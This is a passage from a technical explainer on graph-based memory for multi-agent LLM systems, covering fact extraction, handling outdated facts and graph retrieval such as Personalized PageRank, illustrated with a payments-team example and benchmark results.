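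| System | Recall, Medium | Recall, Long | Accuracy, Medium | Entries extracted, Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 3.2% | 60.9% | 16,291 |
| Mem0, graph variant | 43.3% | 2.2% | 61.9% | 16,230 |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 6.2% | 32.3% | 17,081 |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 53.0% | 60.8% | 22,551 |
| MemOS | 74.1% | 81.9% | 59.6% | 71,793 |

Mem0 found fewer than half of the facts in Medium, with or without its graph. If each fact independently had a 43% chance of being found, only about 8% of three-fact paths would be complete. This estimate is probably too low for the most important facts, because Mem0's recall rises to 65% when weighted by importance. In Long, where the facts are mixed with irrelevant exchanges, both versions of Mem0 found almost none of them.

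MemOS has by far the best recall, but it extracted almost five times as many entries as there were facts on the list. It ignored only 45% of the false details, compared with 56% to 57% for the two versions of Mem0. Several of HaluMem's authors also worked on MemOS, so its lead warrants some caution. Zep has no extraction scores because its interface can't list everything it stored from a session.

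Losses in extraction carry over to later stages. In Medium, Mem0 missed 74% of the required updates. Chen and colleagues attribute most such omissions to extraction, since a system can't update a fact it never stored. MemOS had the highest recall and answered the most questions correctly, 67% in Medium, while Memobase had the lowest recall and answered 35% correctly.

These figures don't show how well extraction can work. Chen and colleagues don't report which extraction models the systems used, as Hu, Wei and colleagues note. In their own tests on Medium, Hu, Wei and colleagues found that a flat store had a recall of 78% to 81%, while their graph had 47% with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and 65% with GPT-4o-mini. They suspect the scoring explains part of the gap, because the list contains single statements while their graph stores descriptions of entities.

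HaluMem also doesn't measure two of the three failures, false merges and duplicate nodes. Its conversations are between one person and an assistant. A coding agent's log, full of file names and error messages, may be easier or harder to extract from.

### A small model trained to extract

Most of these systems call a general-purpose model every time they write to the graph. *G-Long* (Choi, Jang and colleagues, June 2026) trains a small model to do the extraction instead. It fine-tunes Qwen3-8B, an open model, on PersonaExt, a set of conversations labelled with triples about the speakers. For example, when Speaker A says "I love playing tennis on weekends", the label is (Speaker A, hobby, tennis). The training is meant to make the model use a consistent set of relations. A second small model, trained to summarize dialogue, then scores each triple by how much attention it gives that triple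 while writing a summary.

In 50 test conversations, replies based on the small model's triples scored the same as replies based on a large model's triples on two measures of overlap with a reference reply, and slightly better on a third. The scores are based only on the replies, so they may not reflect facts that the small model missed or got wrong in its triples.

A better test of the triples used HippoRAG's search on 50 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark of long conversations. The top three results contained 36% of the evidence with HippoRAG's own extraction and 66% with G-Long's triples. This fits the judgment in *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* that many errors in such systems now come from extraction rather than graph search. But search also matters, because G-Long's own search method reached 90% with the same triples.

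G-Long's GPT-4o-mini fees were $1.56 per thousand test cases, compared with $7.61 for LD-Agent, which uses GPT-4o-mini to summarize conversations and extract traits. These figures exclude the cost of running the small model on the researchers' own hardware. The payments team would also need its own training examples, because PersonaExt covers personal facts and not which service depends on which ledger.

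G-Long doesn't link its triples to the original text, but Choi and colleagues suggest adding such links as a future improvement. Its published examples also show signs of weak entity resolution. One retrieved memory is about "Speaker 2", whose family comes from Alaska, and another is about "SPEAKER2", whose favorite food is steak. If the graph uses the same spellings, it has two nodes for one person, and a search that starts from Alaska won't find that person's favorite food.

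## Updating the graph when facts change

By 10 March the software has turned the Coder's message into a new edge from payments-service to ledger-v2, with a start date of 8 March. The graph still lists the edge to ledger-v1 as current. What the software does with that old edge determines whether the Tester later reaches Basalt or Onyx.

### Four ways to treat the old edge

The software can overwrite the old edge so that it points to ledger-v2, or delete it and store a new one. It can also add the new edge and leave the old one as it is, which makes the memory append-only, or add the new edge and mark the old one as expired, with an end date.

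Overwriting and deleting produce the same graph here, but they would differ if the Coder had written only that payments no longer uses ledger-v1. The software could then delete the edge but would have nothing to replace it with.

| Response | Ledger edges after 10 March | Who maintains the ledger now? | Which ledger handled a refund on 20 February? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite or delete | ledger-v2 | Basalt | No answer, or wrongly ledger-v2 if edges have no dates |
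| Append only | Both, unmarked | Onyx and Basalt, unless the search picks the newer edge | Either, unless the edges have dates |
| Expire | ledger-v1 until 8 March, then ledger-v2 | Basalt, if the search skips expired edges | ledger-v1 |

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measures how often a search ranks an outdated version of a fact above the current one. The test uses 892 facts from Wikidata that changed at least once between 2010 and 2020, such as an athlete's team. A program stores each version in date order and then asks for the current one. Every version names the athlete, so a similarity search has no good basis for ranking the latest first. On the 468 facts in the final test, a store that kept every version ranked an outdated one first for 53% of questions.

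Sorting the two best matches by date raised the share of questions for which the current version ranked first from 46% to 93%. But for 97% of questions, the top five results still contained both a current and an outdated version, and the model that writes the answer reads all five. Murshed also compared two methods that returned the same first result for every question, only one of which had removed the outdated versions. When the text showed no dates, answers based on the store without outdated versions were more accurate by 29.5 percentage points with one model and 65.6 with another.

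Overwriting avoids this problem only if the software can tell that two statements describe the same fact. A rule that overwrote any sufficiently similar entry put the current version first for 86% of questions when every statement used full names. When later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard, the share fell to 51%. Keeping everything and sorting by date reached 74% under the same conditions. The payments team would have the same naming problem with "payment svc" and "payments-service".

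### Two timelines and four timestamps

Zep expires old edges. Its open-source engine, Graphiti, is one of the systems with two timelines, which Yang and colleagues call valid time (in the world) and transaction time (in the software's records). Each edge has two timestamps on each timeline. Suppose that the payments service began to use ledger-v1 on 15 January and that the Coder recorded this on 1 March. After the update, the two edges look like this:

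| Timestamp | Meaning | Edge to ledger-v1 | Edge to ledger-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| created_at | The software added the edge | 1 March | 10 March |
| valid_at | The fact became true | 15 January | 8 March |
| invalid_at | The fact stopped being true | 8 March | Empty |
| expired_at | The software marked the fact as ended | 10 March | Empty |

Rasmussen and colleagues describe how Graphiti fills in these fields. Each message has a reference time, which lets the model convert "two days ago" into 8 March. A language model then checks whether the new edge contradicts any existing edge with a related meaning. If it does and the two facts overlap in time, the software sets the old edge's expired_at to the current time and its invalid_at to the new edge's valid_at.

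With these dates, the graph can answer two questions about 9 March. To find out what was true on that day, a program looks for edges with

valid_at ≤ 9 March < invalid_at

and treats an empty end date as infinitely late. It finds ledger-v2. To find out what the agents believed, or more exactly what the graph would have told them, it looks for edges with

created_at ≤ 9 March < expired_at

and finds ledger-v1. The second search has to ignore invalid_at, because the software wrote that date only on 10 March.

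The answers differ because the service had already moved but no agent had recorded the move. If the Tester wrote to Onyx on 9 March, the first answer alone would make it look careless, but the second shows that it followed the graph correctly. A log that stored only the date of each entry could answer the second question but would date the move two days late.

The method relies on the model's judgment at several points. Two "depends_on" edges don't contradict each other by themselves, since a service can depend on many things. The model has to infer from the word "moved" that one ledger replaced the other. Graphiti also gives priority to newer information, so if the Researcher records an old contract on 12 March, Graphiti can close the correct edge because of the outdated dependency.

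The dates can also be wrong. Until a change in July 2026, Zep sometimes gave a plan or promise a future start date instead of the date someone stated it, and sometimes marked a fact as no longer valid because of a soft deadline.

Marking edges as expired also helps only if the search uses the marks. Murshed found that Graphiti marks outdated facts correctly but that its default search ignores the marks. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) makes a similar criticism of Zep. According to Rasmussen and colleagues, Zep prints each fact's date range in the text it returns, so the model can still detect that the dependency on ledger-v1 ended on 8 March. But the model must then work out which version is current, so a developer who wants only current facts should filter by date before passing them to the model.

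### Why Mem0 stopped deleting

In the 2025 version of Mem0, a language model chose what to do with each new fact. The software retrieved the ten most similar memories, and the model picked one of four operations, which Chhikara and colleagues define roughly as follows:

- **ADD** stores a fact that has no equivalent in the memory, such as the first mention of Basalt.
- **UPDATE** adds detail to an existing memory, such as the reason for the move to ledger-v2.
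- **DELETE** removes a memory that the new fact contradicts, such as the dependency on ledger-v1.
- **NOOP** (no operation) changes nothing, for example when the Coder repeats the announcement.

Only the graph variant already kept conflicting relations and marked them as invalid.

In April 2026 the company removed UPDATE and DELETE. According to Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026), overwriting sometimes erased key details of the original fact, and deletion sometimes removed information that mattered later. Its example is a user who moves from New York to San Francisco. An agent whose memory holds only the new city can't tell what "your old neighborhood" refers to. The payments team would have the same problem in April if a customer disputed a refund from February, because the team would need to know that ledger-v1 had processed it.

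A second reason to keep old facts is that the model can wrongly choose DELETE, and then nothing is left to correct the mistake with. An unnecessary entry takes up storage and may worsen search results, but a later program can still remove it.

Mem0's score on LongMemEval questions about updated facts rose from 79.5 to 93.6 with the new version. The same release also changed the search method and began storing facts stated by the assistant, so dropping deletion may not have caused the gain. On BEAM, a benchmark with conversations of up to ten million tokens, the new version scored 35.7 on resolving contradictions at one million tokens, its lowest result of ten categories at that length, and 32.5 at ten million. This fits Murshed's finding that a model struggles when it receives several versions of one fact.

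The change also moves work from writing to reading. Mem0's *Platform* migration guide warns developers that the number of memories will keep growing, and the system relies on search to rank current information first. Developers with a hard limit have to set expiry dates or clean up periodically.

### Merging, summarizing and fading

A memory that keeps everything eventually needs some way to stay usable. One way is consolidation, which reorganizes stored entries without adding outside information, usually by merging similar entries, summarizing groups of them or letting unused ones fade. All three methods can distort the record.

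Merging duplicate entries makes a shared memory less repetitive but doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, gave teams of six agents a common store and planted false claims among their sources. In one arrangement, Mem0 managed the store and merged duplicates. It absorbed 67% of the entries from agents running on Gemma, an open model, and 86% from those running on Llama, mostly by folding new false claims into false ones already in the store. A false belief remained in 62% of the Gemma runs, the same share as without merging.

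Summarizing loses detail. Rasmussen and colleagues tested this on 500 conversations of about 60 messages, each with a question about something in it. They gave models either the full conversation or only a summary of each session. GPT-4 Turbo answered 94.4% of the questions correctly with the full conversations and 78.6% with the summaries. GPT-4o-mini answered 98.0% and 88.0% correctly, respectively. The loss would probably be smaller for questions about the general course of a conversation, since questions about single details are the hardest to answer from summaries.

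The groups that a graph's summaries describe can also go out of date. When a new entity enters Zep's graph, Zep puts it in the community that most of its neighbors belong to and updates that community's summary. This takes less computation than regrouping the whole graph, but the communities slowly drift from those a full regrouping would produce, so Zep has to rebuild them from time to time.

**Fading** lowers an entry's rank the longer no one uses it. Mem0 gives recently accessed memories a small boost and lets idle ones drop in rank, without deleting or hiding any. This suits conversation, where people mostly return to recent topics. In the payments graph, however, the note that ledger-v1 rounded some refunds wrongly could go unread for a year and then matter a great deal in an audit. The boost can also reinforce itself, because retrieving a high-ranked entry counts as use and keeps its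 rank high, whether or not the entry is right.

As with extraction errors, the safeguard is to keep the original records. Ding and colleagues describe Engram, which first saves each episode in full and later distils it into a graph with two timelines.

Faded and expired entries still exist, so neither method erases a person's data when they ask a company to do so. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) tested Graphiti on such requests and scored some cases as not applicable because Graphiti has no command to remove everything that matches a query. A developer can remove an episode only by its identifier, so they must first find which episodes contain the data.

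### Versioned memory with formal rules

Graphiti and Mem0 let a language model decide what an update should change. *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Park, 2026) proposes rules that every update must obey. The rules come from AGM, the main framework in a branch of logic called belief revision. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published AGM in 1985. Park applies it to Kumiho, a graph memory for agents that keeps every version of what it stores.

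Kumiho stores each topic as an item with a series of revisions, which never change after the software creates them. A movable tag such as "current" points to one revision. The memory's beliefs are the contents of all revisions that have a tag:

B(τ) = ⋃ φ(τ(t)), over all tags t

Here τ(t) is the revision that tag t points to, and φ is that revision's content. Suppose the payments team has an item called payments-ledger whose first revision reads "ledger-v1". When the team moves to ledger-v2, the software creates a second revision that reads "ledger-v2", adds a Supersedes edge from the second revision to the first, and moves the "current" tag to the second. The first revision stays in the graph, but an agent's normal search skips it.

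The software also logs every tag move, so it can reconstruct what the memory held on 9 March. The log covers only transaction time, so the team can know that the service moved on 8 March only if the revision's content includes that date.

Park shows how this procedure relates to the AGM rules and to two others that the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed for finite collections of beliefs:

| Rule | What it requires | Kumiho |
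|---|---|---|
| Success | The memory contains the new belief after the update | Adopted |
| Inclusion | The update adds nothing except the new belief | Adopted |
| Vacuity | If the new belief conflicts with nothing, all the old ones stay | Adopted |
| Consistency | A belief that is consistent in itself doesn't leave the memory contradicting itself | Adopted |
| Extensionality | Logically equivalent inputs have the same effect | Adopted |
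| Relevance and Core-Retainment | Removing a belief takes away only others that helped support it | Adopted |
| Recovery | Removing a belief and adding it back restores everything lost with it | Rejected |
| Superexpansion and Subexpansion | Learning two compatible facts together has the same result as learning one after the other | Left open |

Park rejects Recovery on purpose. Suppose one revision holds both the move to ledger-v2 and the reason for it. If an agent withdraws the move, the whole revision loses its tag. If another agent later records the move again, the new revision contains only what that agent wrote, so the reason doesn't return. Park considers this correct because the software shouldn't guess which old beliefs to revive. An agent that wants them all back can move the tag to the old revision, and the log will record the change.

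The adopted rules guarantee less than they appear to. Park's logic treats every triple as independent and cannot express that a service uses only one ledger, so "payments uses ledger-v1" and "payments uses ledger-v2" never contradict each other. This makes Consistency easy to satisfy, but Vacuity, read strictly, would then require the memory to keep both beliefs, and the update procedure drops the first. Ledger-v2 replaces ledger-v1 only because the agent chooses to store it as a new revision of the same item. The language model therefore still judges whether a new fact replaces an old one, as it does in Graphiti.

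Park's proofs of Relevance and Core-Retainment have a similar weakness. They treat two beliefs as connected if they are in the same revision, but the original rules are stricter and allow a belief to be removed along with another only if it helped to imply the other. Kumiho meets the stricter rules if each revision holds a single belief, which Park supports as an option but not as the default.

Success is a questionable rule for a team. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of belief revision, lists complete deference to new input among the standard criticisms of AGM. If the Researcher records the dependency from an outdated contract, Success requires the memory to accept it. Kumiho passed all 49 of Park's test scenarios for the adopted rules, which shows that the software follows its specification but not that the information it stores is true.

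For agents that build on each other's work, the links between beliefs may be more useful than the rules. Suppose the Tester saves a plan to report failed refunds to Onyx and links it to the payments-ledger revision with a Depends_On edge. When the ledger changes, Kumiho can follow such edges backwards and list the plan for review. This would catch the outdated plan in Liu and colleagues' example of a facility with a new operator. However, the agent must have recorded the link, and it must still decide whether to change the plan. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026) automates part of this with a policy that marks dependent topics for revision whenever a field changes. Park has not yet tested Kumiho with a pipeline of several agents.

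### When no one announces the change

The Coder announced the move, but people and agents often mention a change only indirectly, and then the software has to notice that an old fact no longer holds. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for this, built from 400 invented scenarios. In one, a user says they cycle to work every day and, months later, that they have broken a leg. The second remark doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant planning the next week's commute should take it into account.

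Half of the scenarios involve two statements about the same attribute. A user who lives in Seattle, for example, later sets up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, a change in one attribute undermines a belief about another, as with the broken leg. Chao and colleagues hid both statements in a history of up to 150,000 tokens and asked three questions about each scenario:

- **State resolution** asks directly whether the old belief still holds: does the user still cycle to work?
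- **Premise resistance** takes the old belief for granted: since the user cycles every day, can the assistant write a maintenance plan for the bike?
- **Implicit policy adaptation** mentions neither statement: can the assistant suggest a commute for this week?

A language model graded the answers and agreed with human graders 95.8% of the time. In each cell below, the first percentage is for changes to the same attribute and the second for changes that follow from another attribute.

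| System | State resolution | Premise resistance | Policy adaptation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, full history | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5.4, full history | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, shortened history | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| LightMem | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
| Mem0 | 17% / 3.5% | 1% / 0% | 22% / 6.5% | 8.3% |
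| Zep | 10% / 3% | 0% / 1% | 19% / 3% | 6.0% |
| CUPMem | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

The memory systems all used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so their scores partly reflect its limits. But Zep and Mem0 did no better than the same model did without a memory system, when it read a shortened history that always included both statements. Part of the reason may be that Zep finds contradictions by comparing a new edge with existing edges of related meaning, and a broken leg and a bike commute are not obviously related.

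Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems, more closely. While storing a new statement, it found the old one in 60.5% of cases, but it identified only 3.3% of those old entries as needing an update. For the first two kinds of question, its search later returned the new statement 77.5% of the time. The information was usually available, but neither the software nor the model inferred from it that the old statement was out of date.

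Chao and colleagues' own system, CUPMem, makes that decision when it stores a new statement. It looks for old entries on the same subject and on subjects the change might affect, and a model then marks each one as still valid, outdated, replaced or unknown. When a question assumes something outdated, the system blocks the assumption. CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Its subjects cover everyday personal life, as does the benchmark, so a payments team would need to define its own.

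Some of the scenarios also require a bold inference. In one, a user who has grown used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot, driven indoors by dry heat, and the correct conclusion is that the user has moved away. A cautious assistant might reasonably ask the user first, and in a shared graph this would often be better because other agents would act on the conclusion.

A memory system can also make the opposite mistake of treating every outdated fact as useless. *PACMI* (2026), which tests how systems handle outdated memories, allows an answer to use one as evidence about the past and counts an error only if the answer presents it as current. By that standard, the Tester may cite Onyx when explaining a refund from February, but not when deciding whom to contact about one that failed today.

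## Finding the relevant part of the graph

The Tester needs to find out who maintains the ledger behind the refund test. The graph may hold thousands of facts, but only a few can go into the prompt. According to Yang and colleagues, most systems select them in roughly the same way. The software matches the question to a few seed nodes, follows the edges out from them, scores what it reaches, and gives the best results to the model as text.

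### Matching the question to seed nodes

HippoRAG had a language model pick out the names in a question, such as "refund test", and matched each one to the node with the most similar embedding. *From RAG to Memory*, which presents HippoRAG 2, compares this with two alternatives that use the embedding of the whole question. One matches it to node names. The other matches it to whole triples and uses the subjects and objects of the best matches as seeds.

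Matching the question to triples worked best. On three sets of multi-hop questions, the top five passages included 86% of the passages needed when the software matched triples, 75% when it matched names from the question, and 60% when it compared the whole question with node names. Whole questions and node names differ too much in detail to match well.

Hu, Wei and colleagues found the opposite on LongMemEval. Matching nodes brought 96% of the relevant sessions into the top five, compared with 94% for matching triples. This is probably because they favor nodes with written descriptions, which give the software at least as much text to compare as a triple does.

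For the Tester's question, a triple search would probably return (refund-test, covers, payments-service) and both "maintained_by" triples. HippoRAG 2 has a language model read the five best triples and remove the irrelevant ones. This filtering can't answer the Tester's question, because Onyx still maintains ledger-v1 and neither "maintained_by" triple shows which ledger the test uses.

The filter also makes mistakes. Among 100 questions for which HippoRAG 2 had missed at least one needed passage, the matched triples had nothing in common with the needed passages in 7 cases before filtering and 26 after. In 18 cases the filter left no triples, and the software fell back on an ordinary similarity search.

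### Expanding along the edges

The simplest method is one-hop expansion, which adds every direct neighbor of the seed nodes. Zep and Mem0's graph variant both do this. For the Tester, one hop from refund-test reaches only payments-service and misses Basalt, which is three hops away.

Each extra hop can add many more candidates, depending on the nodes' degree, the number of edges each one has. If every node has 20 neighbors and no two paths meet, a search from a single seed reaches 20 nodes within one hop, 400 within two and 7,620 within three. In real graphs, paths often meet and most nodes have few edges, but a few nodes, called hubs, have hundreds. The payments service could easily become a hub, since every agent on the team records facts about it.

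The software therefore has to rank the candidates, and a poor ranking can cancel the benefit of expanding. Hu, Wei and colleagues found that one-hop expansion lowered recall when they ranked sessions by similarity to the question, and had little effect when they ranked them by their best-matching node. *SAGE* (2026) reports that expansion can push better matches out of the top few results when nodes contain little text.

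Ranking by similarity alone has the same problem as the flat store, because it may discard the fact that payments-service depends on ledger-v2. A score that also reflects a node's position in the graph avoids this.

### Personalized PageRank

HippoRAG and HippoRAG 2 use Personalized PageRank, a variant of the algorithm that Google first used to rank web pages. It can be described as a random walk that starts at a seed node and, at each step, either follows a random edge or jumps back to a seed. A node's score is the share of time the walk spends there in the long run. *Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations* (2025) explains this for a single seed.

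The software can calculate the scores without simulating a walk, by repeating one update until they stop changing. Lau, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Static Graph*, give the formula for HippoRAG 2's graph:

v⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = (1 − d) e + d v⁽ᵏ⁾ T

Here v⁽ᵏ⁾ is the list of all node scores after k updates. The list e gives the probability of restarting at each node, which is zero except at the seeds. The table T gives the probability of moving from each node to each of its neighbors. The damping factor d is the probability that the walker continues, so 1 − d is the probability of a restart. HippoRAG 2 sets d to 0.5.

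Suppose that the only seed is refund-test and that the software has removed the expired edge to ledger-v1. The walker can follow edges in both directions along this chain:

refund-test – payments-service – ledger-v2 – Basalt

Call the four scores r, p, l and b. Half of the time the walker restarts at refund-test, which gives r a fixed 1/2. The rest of r comes from payments-service, where the walker continues with probability 1/2 and then chooses refund-test over ledger-v2 with probability 1/2, which adds p/4. The other equations follow in the same way:

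| Node | Equation | Score | As a decimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund-test | r = 1/2 + p/4 | 26/45 | 0.578 |
| payments-service | p = r/2 + l/4 | 14/45 | 0.311 |
| ledger-v2 | l = p/4 + b/2 | 4/45 | 0.089 |
| Basalt | b = l/4 | 1/45 | 0.022 |

The answer ranks last because, on a chain like this, the score mainly measures closeness to the seed. The best-scoring node is one already named in the question. If the expired edge were still in the graph, Onyx and Basalt would tie at 1/69 each, because the random walk doesn't take dates or relation names into account.

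This is why HippoRAG returns passages rather than nodes. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues score each passage by adding up the scores of the names in it, counting a name each time it appears. Suppose each agent's note contains only the two names in its triple. The Tester's note about the refund test then scores 40/45, the Coder's note about the move 18/45, and the Researcher's note about Basalt 5/45. The Researcher's note still ranks third, and the model can read the supplier's name in it.

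The margin is small, though. If three more notes mention the payments service and nothing else in the graph, each scores 14/45, the note about Basalt drops to sixth place, and a system that returns five passages would miss it.

### How HippoRAG 2 combines the walk with similarity

HippoRAG 2 reduces this risk by making every passage a node, with an edge to each phrase the model extracted from it. After filtering, up to five phrases become seeds. Every passage also becomes a seed, but its similarity to the question counts for only a twentieth as much. The walker therefore sometimes restarts at passages that resemble the question, such as the Researcher's note about who maintains ledger-v2. The walk raises the note about the move, which was likely to rank too low in the flat store, and similarity raises the note about Basalt.

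*From RAG to Memory* works through a real question, "Which county is Erik Hort's birthplace part of?" The top five triples include his birthplace, nationality and profession. The filter keeps the two that give his birthplace, one as Montebello and one as New York, so the seeds are Erik Hort, Montebello and New York. The walk ranks the passage about Hort first, one about a park in Minnesota second and one about Montebello third. The Montebello passage contains the answer, Rockland County. A plain embedding search also found the first two passages but put one about Hertfordshire third, probably because of the county's name.

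Removing the passage nodes lowered the share of needed passages that ranked in the top five from 87% to 81%, while removing the filter lowered it by less than one point.

The walk needs no language model, so before the final answer HippoRAG 2 calls one only to filter triples. *GAAMA* (2026), a memory system for agents, omits that call too. It picks seeds by similarity, collects everything within two hops of them and runs the walk on that small subgraph. Its final score gives the walk a low weight relative to similarity, so the graph can add to the similarity ranking but rarely overrides it.

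### Hubs lead the walk astray

Lau and colleagues criticize HippoRAG 2 for fixing the probabilities in T when it builds the graph, before anyone has asked a question. In their example, the question is which university Marie Curie's doctoral advisor attended. The right path goes from Curie to Gabriel Lippmann to the École Normale Supérieure. But Curie's node also has heavily weighted edges to general topics such as radioactivity, and much of the probability goes to them.

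The same happens in the payments graph if payments-service has 18 more neighbors, each with no other edges. Adding these true facts makes the ledger's supplier, Basalt, harder to find. Its score falls from 0.022 to 0.0024, while each irrelevant neighbor scores 0.0083.

Several systems reduce the influence of common nodes. HippoRAG divides a seed's starting weight by the number of passages that mention it, and *Optimizing Hypergraph-Based RAG* (2026) does much the same. *MemGraphRAG* (2026) applies a gentler penalty based on the logarithm of the degree. These methods change only where the walk starts, so they don't help when a hub lies in the middle of the path.

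*LiteRAG* (2026) applies its penalty during the expansion. It scores a step from node u to node v as

similarity(q, v) × dᵏ × 1 / (1 + δ log(1 + deg(v)) ω(u, v))

Here q is the question, k is the search depth, the factor d lowers the score of distant nodes, and δ sets the strength of the hub penalty. The factor ω weakens the penalty when u and v belong to the same community. This exception matters for the Tester because the only route from the refund test to the supplier, Basalt, goes through the payments service, which is a hub.

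Lau and colleagues' system, CatRAG, adjusts the edges to each question instead. A language model rates each edge that leaves a seed as irrelevant, weak, high or direct, and the software multiplies the edge's weight by a factor that depends on the rating. They measure how often the results contain every passage needed. This matters for a question like the one about the refund test, where two of the three facts are little use. CatRAG improved substantially on HippoRAG 2 by that measure, with smaller gains in ordinary recall. The model rates only the edges that leave the seeds, so a hub two hops away can still divert the walk.

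### Searching summaries first

Broad questions, such as which suppliers the payments team relies on, have no obvious node to start the search from. Systems that keep summaries of node clusters can search the summaries first.

GraphRAG gives the model its community summaries in batches, has it write a partial answer from each batch, and then has it combine the partial answers. This covers the whole collection, but the model must read many summaries for every question. RAPTOR, another document-search system, groups similar passages, summarizes each group, and searches the summaries along with the passages. *From RAG to Memory* found that RAPTOR did poorly on single-fact and multi-hop questions, and attributed this to noise from the model-written summaries.

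Other systems use summaries mainly to decide where to look. They match the question to a summary and then follow its edges down to the original records. LiCoMemory, one of the systems Yang and colleagues describe, links its summaries directly to the pieces of conversation that support them, so the model relies on the original text instead of a paraphrase. But the search can still miss a fact that the summary leaves out. If the summary for payments reads only "works with external ledger providers", a search for Basalt may never open that part of the graph.

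### Letting the model choose each step

All these methods follow a fixed procedure once they have the seeds. Alternatively, a language model can read what the search has found so far and decide where to look next, as in MRAgent (Ji, Li and Hooi, 2026, *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved*).

MRAgent's graph links cues, which are keywords such as a person's name, to contents, which are the stored events and facts. Each link has a tag, a short label that describes how the cue and content are connected. Topic nodes sit above the events and group those with a common theme.

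At each turn, the model either answers or calls tools that move through the graph. One tool returns the events for a cue and tag, another returns the time of an event, and a third returns the text around an event. The model can also go backwards from an event to its other cues. It gets at most eight turns per question, with up to ten tool calls per turn.

For the Tester's question, the model could start from the cue "refund-test" and find the event that mentions payments-service. The payments-service cue might have 20 tags, such as "ledger move", "on-call rota" and "logo change". The model would choose by label and open only "ledger move", which limits the hub problem because it avoids reading the events behind the other tags.

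The model can also find evidence that is not connected to the seeds by any edge. In one example, a question links Nate's video game tournaments to something Caroline did, but the graph doesn't connect the two. The model finds that the relevant tournament was in July and searches for what Caroline was doing then.

Ji and colleagues give a proof that choosing each step in response to earlier results is strictly more powerful than choosing all of them in advance. For example, suppose every node in a tree has two children and a note identifying which one to follow, with the answer at the bottom. If the tree is ten levels deep, a search that follows the notes needs 11 retrievals. A search that must choose its 11 nodes beforehand has at most an 11 in 1,024 chance of retrieving the answer. This advantage depends on needing each note to choose the next step, which the Tester's chain does not require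 because each node along it has only one current continuation.

The researchers tested MRAgent on LongMemEval and on LoCoMo, a set of conversations that each span up to 35 sessions. The table gives the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini judged correct.

| Test | Model | MRAgent | Best other memory system |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo, all questions | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.2% | 68.3% (Mem0) |
| LoCoMo, all questions | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.3% | 78.6% (LangMem) |
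| LoCoMo, multi-hop | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.2% | 68.8% (Mem0) |
| LoCoMo, multi-hop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.2% | 75.9% (Mem0) |
| LongMemEval | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.0% | 54.9% (MemoryOS) |

Further tests support the stepwise design. With the same graph, letting the model reason over several turns worked better than a single retrieval. Allowing more searches per turn helped only a little and couldn't replace extra turns. The model also stopped early when it could, using about two turns for single-hop questions and three for multi-hop ones.

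The MRAgent comparison leaves out Zep and HippoRAG 2, so it doesn't show that letting a model choose its steps through the graph works better than a random walk. It also covers only four of LongMemEval's question types and omits the one about facts that change. MRAgent might do poorly on those questions because it never updates or merges what it has stored.

Ji and colleagues report that MRAgent used 118,000 tokens per LongMemEval question, including those used to build the graph. Mem0 used 245,000, A-Mem 632,000 and LangMem almost 3.3 million. MRAgent took 586 seconds and Mem0 took 533. MRAgent's token count is surprisingly low and may be incomplete. Each conversation history is about 115,000 tokens long, and the software must read it at least once to build the graph, which would leave about 3,000 tokens for several turns of searching.

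Even if the total is right, it doesn't separate the one-time cost of building the graph from the cost of each question. A team that queries the same graph hundreds of times a day would care mostly about the cost per question. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that questions requiring many steps take longer than a single search. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues found that HippoRAG's single search was at least ten times cheaper and six to thirteen times faster than a method that alternates searching and reasoning.

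### What to return to the prompt

Once the software has found the right part of the graph, it can give the model the triples, the descriptions of the nodes or the original text. Three triples, each a short line, are enough for the Tester to identify Basalt. The descriptions and original text can also give the reason for the move.

These options differ greatly in length. Storage figures from Hu, Wei and colleagues for one version of LongMemEval imply an average of about 2,200 tokens per session and 23 per node description. Their system returns either five sessions or twenty descriptions, roughly 11,000 and 460 tokens respectively. The descriptions it retrieves are probably longer than average, because people and things that come up often collect more text. Even so, the gap helps explain why their graph beat a flat store on this benchmark when both returned sessions but lost when both returned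 only extracted text. The flat store's extracted notes were much longer than the graph's descriptions, averaging about 270 tokens each.

Returning original passages can bring back facts that have expired in the graph. The software can remove the expired edge between payments-service and ledger-v1, but a January message about that dependency still mentions both. In HippoRAG 2's design, the message would keep its edges to the two nodes, so the walk could still reach it and pass through it to ledger-v1. The model might then receive the old message along with the new one. A team that returns passages should therefore at least print their dates, and preferably mark those whose facts have expired.

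If every triple points to its source, as in Zep, a system can also return the triples first and let the agent open the sources when it needs them. The Tester would then get the path to Basalt in a few dozen tokens.

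## Do graphs recall past facts better than flat stores?

Graph memories have beaten flat stores at recalling facts from earlier conversations, but not consistently. The result depends on what the nodes contain, which model builds the graph, what text the search returns and how good the competing flat store is. Most of the evidence comes from two benchmarks, LoCoMo and LongMemEval, which test whether a system can find and combine facts, not whether earlier experience helps an agent do its next task better.

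### Two tests of recall

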